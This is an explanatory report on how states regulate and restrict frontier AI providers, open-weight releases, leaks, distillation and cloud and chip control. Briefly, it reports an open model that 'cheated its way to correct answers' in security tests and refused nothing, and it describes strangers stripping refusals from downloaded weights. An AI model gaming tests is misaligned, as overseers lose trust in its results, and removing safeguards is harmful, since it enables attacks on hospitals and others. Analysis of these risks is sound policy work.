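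A successful frontier provider would easily exceed Korea's revenue thresholds for foreign companies. When the ministry published its plans in September 2025, the Asia Business Daily ran the headline *OpenAI and Google Must Appoint Local Representatives*. Korea's thresholds for reaching foreign companies are exceptionally high, according to a critical analysis published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, and that may be true for small companies.

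The small penalty is a bigger weakness. A company that fails to appoint a representative risks a fine of up to 30 million won, or about $21,000, according to TIMEWELL, a Japanese company that advises businesses on the law. A provider with $20 billion in annual turnover takes in $21,000 about every 33 seconds. Chambers' *Doing Business In* (2026) gives the same maximum for defying a corrective order on "high-impact" AI, the law's category for sensitive uses. The ministry is also generally deferring fines for at least the first year, except in cases of serious harm such as loss of life.

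### What European regulators got from Clearview AI

Clearview AI, a company in New York, is the best-documented example of an AI company pursued by regulators in countries where it has almost no presence, though it is not a frontier provider. It has copied tens of billions of photographs from the internet and turned each face into a numerical code. When police upload a picture of a suspect, Clearview returns other pictures of the same person, with links to where they appeared. Its database includes millions of Europeans who never agreed to be in it.

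| Country | Penalty | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Italy, 2022 | €20 million and an order to delete Italians' data | Unpaid in April 2025, with the data still on Clearview's servers |
| Greece, 2022 | €20 million | No known payment |
| France, from 2022 | €20 million, then €5.2 million for not showing that it had complied | No known payment |
| Netherlands, 2024 | €30.5 million, and up to €5.1 million more for continuing | Clearview did not object, and there is no known payment |
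| United Kingdom, 2022 | £7.5 million and an order to delete UK residents' data | Clearview appealed, and the case continues |

The privacy group noyb puts Clearview's EU fines at roughly €100 million and says the company ignored them. The group has filed complaints against Clearview, so it is not a neutral source, but Italy's regulator confirms the part of noyb's account that concerns Italy.

France tried to increase the pressure on Clearview AI gradually. According to the IAPP's *CNIL orders additional 5.2M euro fine against Clearview AI*, the French regulator gave the company two months to comply and threatened a penalty of €100,000 for each day after that. The later €5.2 million fine equals 52 days at that rate. But a daily penalty adds no pressure on a company that doesn't intend to pay the original fine.

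Italy hopes the United States will help it collect a fine from Clearview AI. In Biometric Update's *Italian regulator holds out hopes to collect fine from Clearview AI*, the Italian commissioner Guido Scorza said he was working with the FTC to notify Clearview formally, after which an American judge might order it to cooperate. He regretted that he had no international convention to use. His plan looks optimistic, given how American courts usually treat foreign fines. It also depends on American goodwill, which may be disappearing. In August 2025 the FTC's chairman warned American technology companies that weakening Americans' privacy to satisfy European or British rules could break US law, and the law firm Dechert (2026) reports tensions between US and European regulators over cooperation on digital enforcement.

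The Dutch regulator looked for targets it could reach more easily than Clearview itself. It banned the use of Clearview in the Netherlands and warned companies that work with Clearview of "hefty fines", according to Fortune (2024). That could deter a Dutch business, but Clearview had few European customers to lose because it had never fully launched there. The regulator also considered penalising Clearview's directors personally, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *Netherlands’ DPA fines Clearview AI €30.5 million*.

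In October 2025 noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria against Clearview and its managers. The group points out that executives could face prison, particularly if they travelled to Europe. The Star's *Clearview AI faces criminal complaint in Austria for suspected privacy violations* (2025) describes the complaint as a test of whether criminal law can work where fines have had limited success. Criminal law could work better against the head of a frontier provider, who is likely to have business in Europe, than against someone who can easily avoid travelling there. But the AI Act's fines for general-purpose models apply only to the provider, so prosecutors would need an offence under another law.

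### The British appeal

Clearview did fight the British penalty, and the case shows how long it can take just to decide whether a country's rules apply. The regulator issued the fine in May 2022. In 2023 a tribunal held that the regulator had no power to fine Clearview, because the company served foreign police and government agencies. A higher tribunal reversed that decision in October 2025 and sent the case back for a ruling on the fine itself, according to the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025). Clearview appealed again, and the Court of Appeal heard the case in October 2026. By early December, more than four years after the fine, the court had not reported a judgment and it was still unsettled whether Clearview has to pay.

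UK data protection law covers a foreign company if its use of personal data relates to monitoring the behaviour of people in the UK. Rijo (2026), in *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*, sets out the three disputed points, mostly from the written argument of Privacy International, a charity supporting the regulator:

1. Does Clearview itself monitor people's behaviour? If so, its appeal fails.
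2. If it doesn't, is it enough that Clearview's work relates to monitoring by its clients?
3. If that is enough, is Clearview exempt because those clients are foreign states?

Clearview argues that collecting and organising images is not monitoring, and that the law covers only companies that do the monitoring themselves. Its lawyer said 190 of its 236 clients are police, federal investigative or military bodies, and the rest also work in law enforcement or national security, according to Biometric Update's *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*. Clearview also says the deletion order would put it out of business, presumably because it cannot reliably tell which faces belong to UK residents.

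If the regulator wins on the second point, an AI provider abroad with no British customers could fall under UK data protection law because its foreign customers use its product to monitor people in Britain. British Columbia's Court of Appeal has already gone a long way in this direction. In February 2026 it upheld an order against Clearview even though the company had stopped doing business in the province (Feltrin 2026, *Beyond BC*). The court thought that systematically collecting residents' data could connect a company to the province closely enough for its law to apply. But a wider rule doesn't enable regulators to seize any more of Clearview's money.

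### DeepSeek leaves the Italian app stores

DeepSeek's chatbot became very popular in January 2025, and Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, asked the Chinese companies behind it what they did with Italians' data. The app disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores the next day, according to ANSA's *Privacy authority opens probe into DeepSeek* (2025). The companies then replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. The Garante's *Intelligenza artificiale* (2025) calls this reply entirely unsatisfactory. On 30 January the Garante ordered the companies to stop processing Italian users' data, with immediate effect.

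DeepSeek's app disappeared from the app stores the day before the Garante's order, and Romano writes that the companies removed it themselves. Global Trade Alert's *Italy* (2025) is therefore probably wrong to record that the Garante blocked the app from the stores. The Garante's earlier request for information seems to have had more effect on the stores than the order did.

Romano notes that people who had already registered could still use the service after the app was removed. Bird & Bird's *The Garante imposes a definitive limitation on the processing* adds that Italians could still reach the website, although DeepSeek was restricting new accounts because of attacks on its systems. The Garante took this continued access as proof that the companies were offering a service in Italy and therefore had to appoint an EU representative under data protection law.

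A provider's wish to keep a market can matter more than whether it has an office there. OpenAI reacted very differently to a similar order from the Garante in 2023. It had no EU office, but it blocked ChatGPT for Italian users within a day or so and restored it about four weeks later, after adding privacy information and age checks. OpenAI was selling subscriptions and wanted to stay in Europe, so the Garante could get changes without collecting a fine. DeepSeek's own response also varied by country. In South Korea, it suspended new downloads in February 2025 and resumed them in April after changing its privacy terms.

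### When the fine cannot be collected

As Goldsmith and Wu argue, a regulator that cannot make the provider pay can still give orders to local intermediaries, meaning other companies on its own territory. But each available measure leaves some users with access to the model.

| Measure | Who has to act | Who can still use the model |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking the website | Internet providers | People who hide their location, for example with a VPN |
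| Removing the app | Apple and Google | People who have the app or use the website |
| Stopping payments | Banks and card companies | Users of free services, or people who pay from abroad |
| Ending hosting | Cloud companies with a local business | Anyone, if the provider has its own servers |
| Penalising customers | Local businesses | Private users and people who hide their use |

Under the UK's Online Safety Act, the regulator, Ofcom, can ask a court to order payment and advertising companies to stop serving a website, or internet providers and app stores to block it. The AI Act's chapter on general-purpose models is narrower. Under *Article 93*, the European Commission asks the provider itself to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. National authorities have more options against an AI system built on the model, because EU product safety rules let them require internet companies to restrict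 access to a website if there is a serious risk and no other measure would work.

Payment bans would have done little against DeepSeek, whose chatbot was free, but they would do more against a provider that depends on subscriptions. Italy also could not enforce an order against DeepSeek's servers in China. Pressure on cloud companies works best when a provider rents computing power from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, because all three have large businesses in Europe that they would not want to risk.

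Blocking also protects people from only some kinds of harm. It can keep Italians' conversations out of a foreign company's files. But if Italy blocks a hosted model that can write computer worms, a criminal in another country can still use the model to attack a hospital in Milan. Clearview's critics face the same problem, because they object to what foreign police can do with Europeans' faces. To prevent harm from users abroad, a state needs cooperation from the provider or the government that controls it.

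### China checks services before release

A provider's home government can directly reach the company's directors, bank accounts and offices. The United States used this power in June to make Anthropic cut off foreign users of Fable. China routinely uses the same power before a service is released to the public.

Under rules in force since August 2023, a company that offers generative AI to the public in mainland China must pass a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China if the service could influence public opinion or mobilise people. In practice, this covers most chatbots. The regulator had registered 302 services by the end of 2024.

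Under a 2024 technical standard for the assessment, companies should keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and test the model on a sample of at least 1,000. The model should give acceptable answers to at least 90% of that sample, and refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions that it ought to refuse. Many of the forbidden answers are political, so the rules control what Chinese users can get from a model more than who can use it.

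China's filing rules apply only to services offered to the public in mainland China. A Chinese provider could therefore offer a dangerous model only to foreigners without filing, although other Chinese laws might apply. If a foreign service reaches Chinese users in breach of the rules, the regulator can tell other organisations to take technical measures, usually blocking. China therefore faces much the same limits as Italy when the provider is abroad.

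### Who can switch off the servers?

A provider may be based in one country and run its servers in another. In 2025, for example, OpenAI and its partners announced a large data centre in Abu Dhabi. If OpenAI served customers in Kenya from there, the governments of the United States, the United Arab Emirates and Kenya would each have some control over access.

| Government | What it can do directly | What it cannot do alone |
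|---|---|---|
| United States | Order OpenAI to stop running the model, if it has a legal basis | Enter the data centre |
| United Arab Emirates | Seize the machines or cut their power | Stop the same model running in other countries |
| Kenya | Block the service and penalise local businesses that use it | Stop either the company or the machines |

The American government rarely needs to enter the building where a model runs, because it can order OpenAI to have its engineers shut the model down remotely. A similar dispute over data stored abroad began in 2013, when American prosecutors demanded emails that Microsoft kept in Dublin and Microsoft argued that a US warrant could not reach them. Congress settled the matter in 2018 with the CLOUD Act, which requires providers under US jurisdiction to hand over data they control even if they store it abroad. The Act covers evidence rather than shutdowns,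 but it relies on the same power over the company. The host country may forbid what the United States demands, in which case the company has to break one country's law to obey the other's.

Seizing machines is less precise. OpenAI could send Kenyan requests to a data centre in another country, perhaps with only a short interruption. But the seizure might give the Emirati authorities a copy of the weights, and they could run the model themselves if OpenAI had not encrypted them well. Placing servers abroad gives the host country some power over the provider, even if that country never regulates AI.

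Data centres in orbit would be outside every country's territory. In January 2026, SpaceX, xAI's parent company, asked American regulators for permission to launch up to a million satellites to serve as data centres. Under Article VIII of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, the state that registers a space object keeps jurisdiction and control over it. Article VI requires states to authorise and continually supervise what private companies do in space. If the United States registered SpaceX's satellites, it could order the company to stop running a model on them, and no other government could lawfully seize them. Another country, such as Kenya, could still refuse to license ground stations on its territory or block the service there.

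Moving to orbit would therefore increase the home state's share of control. Only a launching state can register a satellite, which limits a company's ability to choose a country with lenient supervision. The country a rocket takes off from counts as a launching state, so the United States would always be one of the states eligible to register a satellite launched from Florida.

### Do providers leave?

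A provider that dislikes a country's rules can withhold its product there, and whether it does depends mainly on how much it would lose by leaving. Suppose a provider makes a yearly profit of $200 million in one country and $5 billion in the EU. If either demanded a safeguard that cost $300 million a year, the provider would leave the country but comply in the EU. Small states therefore have less control over foreign providers in practice than in law, unless several of them make the same demand.

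Providers have withheld some AI products from Europe. Google postponed the EU launch of its chatbot Bard in June 2023, after Ireland's data regulator said it had received too little information, and launched it the following month. In 2024 Meta excluded companies based in the EU from the licence for its Llama 3.2 image-reading models, having blamed unpredictable European regulation. Services other than AI have also withdrawn. Ofcom said in November 2026 that several websites at high risk of hosting intimate images shared without consent had blocked British users, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *This week's Tech-law round-up*. Ofcom might count that as a success, since the aim was to protect people in Britain.

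Moving the whole company is much rarer. None of the seven providers on Sexton's list appears to have moved its headquarters abroad to escape AI rules. A move would disrupt staff and investors, and would not avoid a law like the AI Act, which applies wherever the provider is established. It could weaken the old home state's power over the company, but that state may resist. Manus, a company that makes AI agents, moved from China to Singapore in 2025 and agreed in December of that year to sell itself to Meta. Within days, China's commerce ministry announced a review of the deal.

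### Trade retaliation

Governments may also defend their companies against foreign regulators. Bloomberg reports that proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic could increase tensions with the United States, because President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies. Trade monitors can also count such enforcement as protectionism. Global Trade Alert lists Italy's action against DeepSeek as a harmful trade measure.

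US trade pressure has sometimes made other governments back down. Canada dropped its tax on digital services in June 2025, two days after Trump broke off trade talks over it. That December, the US trade office threatened fees or restrictions on European service companies if the EU continued to penalise American ones. It named Mistral, France's only frontier provider, among those companies, so Mistral could suffer because of a European case against its American rivals.

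The Commission still enforces its technology laws, however. In December 2025 it fined Elon Musk's social network X €120 million, despite months of American warnings. Later that month the US government barred entry to Thierry Breton, the former commissioner who had promoted the law behind the fine.

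## What happens when the model is outside the provider's hands?

On 4 November 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of its model Kimi K3.1 Pro. Nobody, including Moonshot, can get the downloaded copies back. People who have a copy can run the model without an account, and Moonshot cannot see what they ask it. A hospital could still sue Moonshot, and a foreign regulator could fine it over the release, though the regulator might never collect the money.

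The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests frontier models. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a provider that publishes weights cannot improve the safeguards on copies already downloaded. Before release, it can train the model to refuse harmful requests, but people who have the weights can often undo that training easily. Even without this step, the open-weight models that AISI tested showed little resistance to harmful requests.

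Fines and lawsuits can therefore influence the decision to publish a model, but they can't control the model afterwards. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue more generally that an irreversible decision can be meaningfully controlled only before it is made. If Anthropic learned three weeks after a release that its model would write computer worms, it could add a classifier that day. Moonshot could publish a safer version, but people who wanted to make worms would keep using the old one.

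Some companies offer a model through their own servers before they publish its weights. Moonshot did this with Kimi K3, whose weights it promised for the end of July. Testers could use the time in between to look for dangers while the company can still decide not to publish. But AISI planned to compare Kimi K3 with closed models only after the weights were out, when a bad result could no longer affect the release.

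### Theft and leaks

Thieves can also take weights that a provider never meant to publish. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, point out that this can happen before a model's release, so a rule about releases would come too late. They expect thieves to have more resources as models become more useful to states. Restricting a model like Claude Mythos Preview to vetted customers doesn't remove this risk, and may make its weights more attractive to steal.

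In two well-documented cases, models leaked from copies that the provider itself had shared. In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a language model, and let researchers apply for its weights. According to Anderljung and colleagues, users had posted the weights on several websites within a week, in breach of Meta's terms. In January 2024 a model from the French company Mistral appeared online, and the company's chief executive said an employee of an early customer had leaked it. Vetting the recipients did not protect either company, because a single careless or disloyal person could leak the model.

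A provider whose model is stolen has no more control over the copy than if it had published the weights, and it may not know who has them. Its legal position depends mostly on how well it protected the weights. The AI Act requires such protection for models with systemic risk, and under the Future of Life Institute's product liability bill, a court would consider security against theft when deciding whether a model was defective. Neither rule would do much about the thief. If the thief is a foreign intelligence service, it would probably keep its copy secret, so outsiders could not count that copy when measuring how far a capability has spread.

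### Training a rival on a model's answers

Distillation can pass on some of a model's ability without the weights leaving the provider's servers. In March 2023, Stanford researchers used answers from an OpenAI model to adapt LLaMA into a ChatGPT-like system called Alpaca for less than $600. They later took Alpaca offline over cost and safety concerns, but Anderljung and colleagues note that the code and instructions for reproducing it stayed public.

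A provider that hosts its own model can resist distillation by closing the accounts used for it, if it can identify them. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages under 700 exchanges per account, which a busy law office might also produce. The provider has to notice that thousands of accounts are working together, and it may miss this if it checks each customer separately.

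Distillation probably copies some abilities better than others. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3 trailed the leading US models by a wide margin on offensive hacking in a joint British and American government test, and suggests that distillation may explain the gap. One plausible reason is that a rival can copy only the answers it gets, so classifiers that block the most dangerous answers also keep them out of the rival's training data. But a rival can still develop the missing ability itself.

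### Open models under the AI Act

Moonshot would owe the same duties under the AI Act for an open model with systemic risk as Anthropic does, but publishing the weights makes several of them harder to meet. Moonshot would have to reduce the risks before release, because it could do little afterwards. It would have no logs from other people's servers, so it could report only the incidents it heard about.

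The voluntary code of practice ends the security commitment once a model's weights are public, because there is then nothing left to protect from theft. It also exempts any model less capable than one already available for download, so as open models improve, the code requires protection for fewer closed ones.

Providers of some leading open models may not have these duties. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5, published in January 2026, took 5.8 × 10^24 operations to train, a little over half the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk and far below the American one. It scored 148 on Epoch's index of general capability. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150 and took about 11 times as much computing power to train, though that estimate is much rougher. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, notes that the Commission can also classify a model by its capabilities. He thinks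 this works best when regulators have only a few leading companies to watch.

### Who answers for a modified model?

A stranger could download Kimi K2.5, remove its refusals and publish the result. Under the Commission's rule of thumb, the stranger would become a provider only if the modification used more than a third of the original training compute (about 1.9 × 10^24 operations). Removing refusals takes a tiny fraction of that, so the stranger would owe none of a model provider's duties, although criminal law would still apply. Moonshot would remain the provider of the original but could do nothing about the altered copy.

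The Future of Life Institute's bill addresses liability for modified models more directly. The original developer escapes liability as the manufacturer only if someone else made a "substantial alteration", which has two requirements:

- The change materially affected the model's capabilities, behaviour or risks in a way the developer could not reasonably have foreseen at release or at its last update.
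- The change was the proximate cause of the harm.

The developer has to prove both on the balance of probabilities. If it succeeds, the person who altered the model becomes the manufacturer for that harm. Routine fine-tuning never counts as a substantial alteration, and neither does any change the developer should have known the release would make possible.

That last exclusion would leave the publisher responsible in most cases. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Anthropic, while testing Z.ai's GLM-5.3, produced a version with weaker refusals that could still do most ordinary tasks. After a public finding like this, a publisher could hardly claim that nobody foresaw the removal of its safeguards. The publisher would have a better defence if someone had spent months training the model on secret military data and given it a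 new ability.

The rule seems fair to a hospital wrecked by a worm, because the hospital may never find the stranger responsible. But it would put more pressure on publishers with American assets than on those without. Amazon, which published a model called Ergo in December 2026, would have to take a judgment seriously, while Moonshot might ignore one, and people could still download its models.

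Under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, too, someone who substantially modifies a product and then markets it counts as its manufacturer. The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, so a hobbyist who gave away the altered Kimi might not be liable under it.

### How far behind are open models?

Publication matters much more for control over the frontier because open models are months behind closed ones rather than years. Epoch AI put the average lag at four months for the period from 1 January to 28 May 2026. For each day, it found the last date on which the leading model was not significantly better than that day's best open model. This test is lenient because an open model could pass with a somewhat lower score. When Epoch required the open model to score strictly higher, the lag grew to six months.

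In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) uses a different index and counts the days since a publicly available closed model first reached the open model's score. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind Claude Fable 5.1 when Moonshot published it. By 3 December the gap had grown to 93 days, because no better open model had appeared.

AISI compared the hacking abilities of open and closed models on 70 short tasks and on longer attacks against simulated networks. The open model GLM-5.2 was about four months behind closed models on the short tasks and nearly seven months behind on the longer attacks. AISI had measured gaps of 6 to 10 months for models released from January to September 2025. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put the newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on Epoch's cyber index.

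| Measurement | Ability | Open model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | General | The best available each day | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | General | Amazon Ergo, the leading American open model | 177 days |

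Single tests can give quite different results. On one benchmark of attacks on Google's Chrome browser, Anthropic found that GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview, Anthropic's restricted April model, in 56. Z.ai published GLM-5.3 in August, so on that test it nearly matched Mythos Preview about four months later. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in making open weights look dangerous. But Irregular, a security firm that also tests models for Anthropic, called GLM-5.3's results the strongest it had recorded for any open model, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). The model refused nothing and completed three of 13 simulated attacks at least once.

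Open models may be further behind closed ones than the general indexes suggest. Epoch AI warns that open models tend to do worse on private tests, possibly because their makers train harder for the public ones. Companies with closed models also don't always release their best ones, so their lead may be longer than release dates show.

### How long does a restriction keep a capability scarce?

Suppose a provider releases a model with a dangerous new ability on 1 January, and its government restricts the model the same day. If downloadable models lag four to seven months behind, anyone could download a comparable one between May and August. If the government instead acted on 1 March, the restriction would keep the ability scarce for only two to five months.

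This estimate assumes that no other company offers the same ability sooner. In June, Anthropic found that several rival models could already do what Amazon's researchers had done with Fable 5. If so, restricting Fable did not keep that ability scarce. The estimate also assumes that future lags will resemble past ones, that companies will keep publishing their best open models, and that a general or cyber score tracks the particular ability that worries the government. If rivals depend on distilling the restricted model, the restriction could lengthen the lag.

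A rough check is to compare Fable 5 with Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out 148 days after Fable 5's release. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored higher on Raschka's index, so even if the Commerce Department had kept its June order in force, foreigners could have downloaded a model with more general ability than Fable 5 by early November. They would probably have had to wait longer for one as good at hacking.

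A lag of a few months can still be valuable. AISI calls it "preparation time", in which defenders with access to the best closed models can find and fix flaws before attackers get similar tools. A hospital would benefit if it installed security updates within six weeks, but not if it took a year. Even quick installation may not be enough. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, GLM-5.3 turned published fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users had received the updates, for roughly $1,000 per attack.

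### The case for open weights

Open models are also attractive because their providers cannot withdraw them. When Anthropic switched off Fable 5 in June, customers had no say. If the lease-review firm had run its tool on a downloaded model, no foreign official could have stopped it, and the paralegal's documents would have stayed on the firm's machines. AISI lists privacy and a stable base that providers cannot change among the benefits of open weights.

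Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) argues for independence from large providers with examples from New Zealand and East Africa. A New Zealand broadcaster builds speech models for the Māori language under a licence that keeps the recordings with the communities that made them. East African farmers can diagnose a diseased cassava leaf with a model on a phone that has no signal. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, is an advocate for open technology, but companies that rent out frontier models do have little commercial reason to build either kind of model.

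Open models also compete on price. A long hacking test cost AISI about $85 with two of Anthropic's Opus models, compared with an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks behind Anthropic's growth. European businesses that don't want to depend on American or Chinese companies can use Mistral, which published its Large 4 model in the same week as Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier*.

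Outside researchers can examine published weights without asking the provider, and some of AISI's safety research depends on this. But researchers can't learn everything about how a company made a model from its weights. Mozilla checked 16 notable open releases and found that none included the information about training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires.

Open models can help defenders too. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself against OpenAI's agents in July, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can.

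Both can be right about different models. Diagnosing cassava disease doesn't require a model that can attack Chrome, so a limit on publishing the few most dangerous models would not hurt the farmers. It would hurt a security team abroad that cannot get into Anthropic's or OpenAI's vetted programmes, because an open model may be the only strong one available to it.

### Platforms, clouds and chips

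Once the publisher has lost control of a model, a government can turn to the companies that people need to get or run it. Websites that host weights can remove a download page, which will stop some casual users, but other sites can soon offer the same file, as happened after the LLaMA leak.

Cloud companies can do more, because the largest open models need expensive hardware. Amazon's Ergo has about 1.1 trillion weights. At one byte each, they need 1.1 terabytes of memory, about as much as 35 of the best consumer graphics cards have. Most users will therefore rent machines or pay a hosting company to run the model. A hosting company that answers requests through an API can verify customers, scan prompts and close accounts, much as Anthropic does with Claude. A company that only rents out servers knows who is paying but normally cannot read the prompts. Amazon could refuse to run Ergo for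 a suspicious customer on its own cloud, but the customer could run it on another company's servers.

A rule for cloud companies would reach people who run downloaded models only if it covered using models as well as training them. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify their foreign customers and report those training large models that could help with cyberattacks. The reporting duty would not apply to customers who only run a downloaded model. According to The Next Web, the White House's voluntary testing scheme also leaves out open models.

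Control through the cloud may also be temporary. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough for consumer graphics cards matched frontier performance within a year. If open models that run on large servers take four to seven months to catch up with the frontier, most users, including criminals, would need the cloud companies for roughly five to eight months before they could run a comparable model at home.

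Chip suppliers have the least control over a published model. They know who buys their chips but not what the buyers run on them, and chips already sold keep working. They have more influence over the next model, because training it takes large numbers of chips. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022, yet Moonshot still came within 64 days of the best closed models. The lag might have been shorter without the restrictions. Caputo warns that chip controls become less effective if progress comes less from bigger training runs and more from better methods, which more companies could afford. He suggests that regulators also track the computing power that models use while answering. This could reveal a large hosting business, but probably not one person running a model at home.
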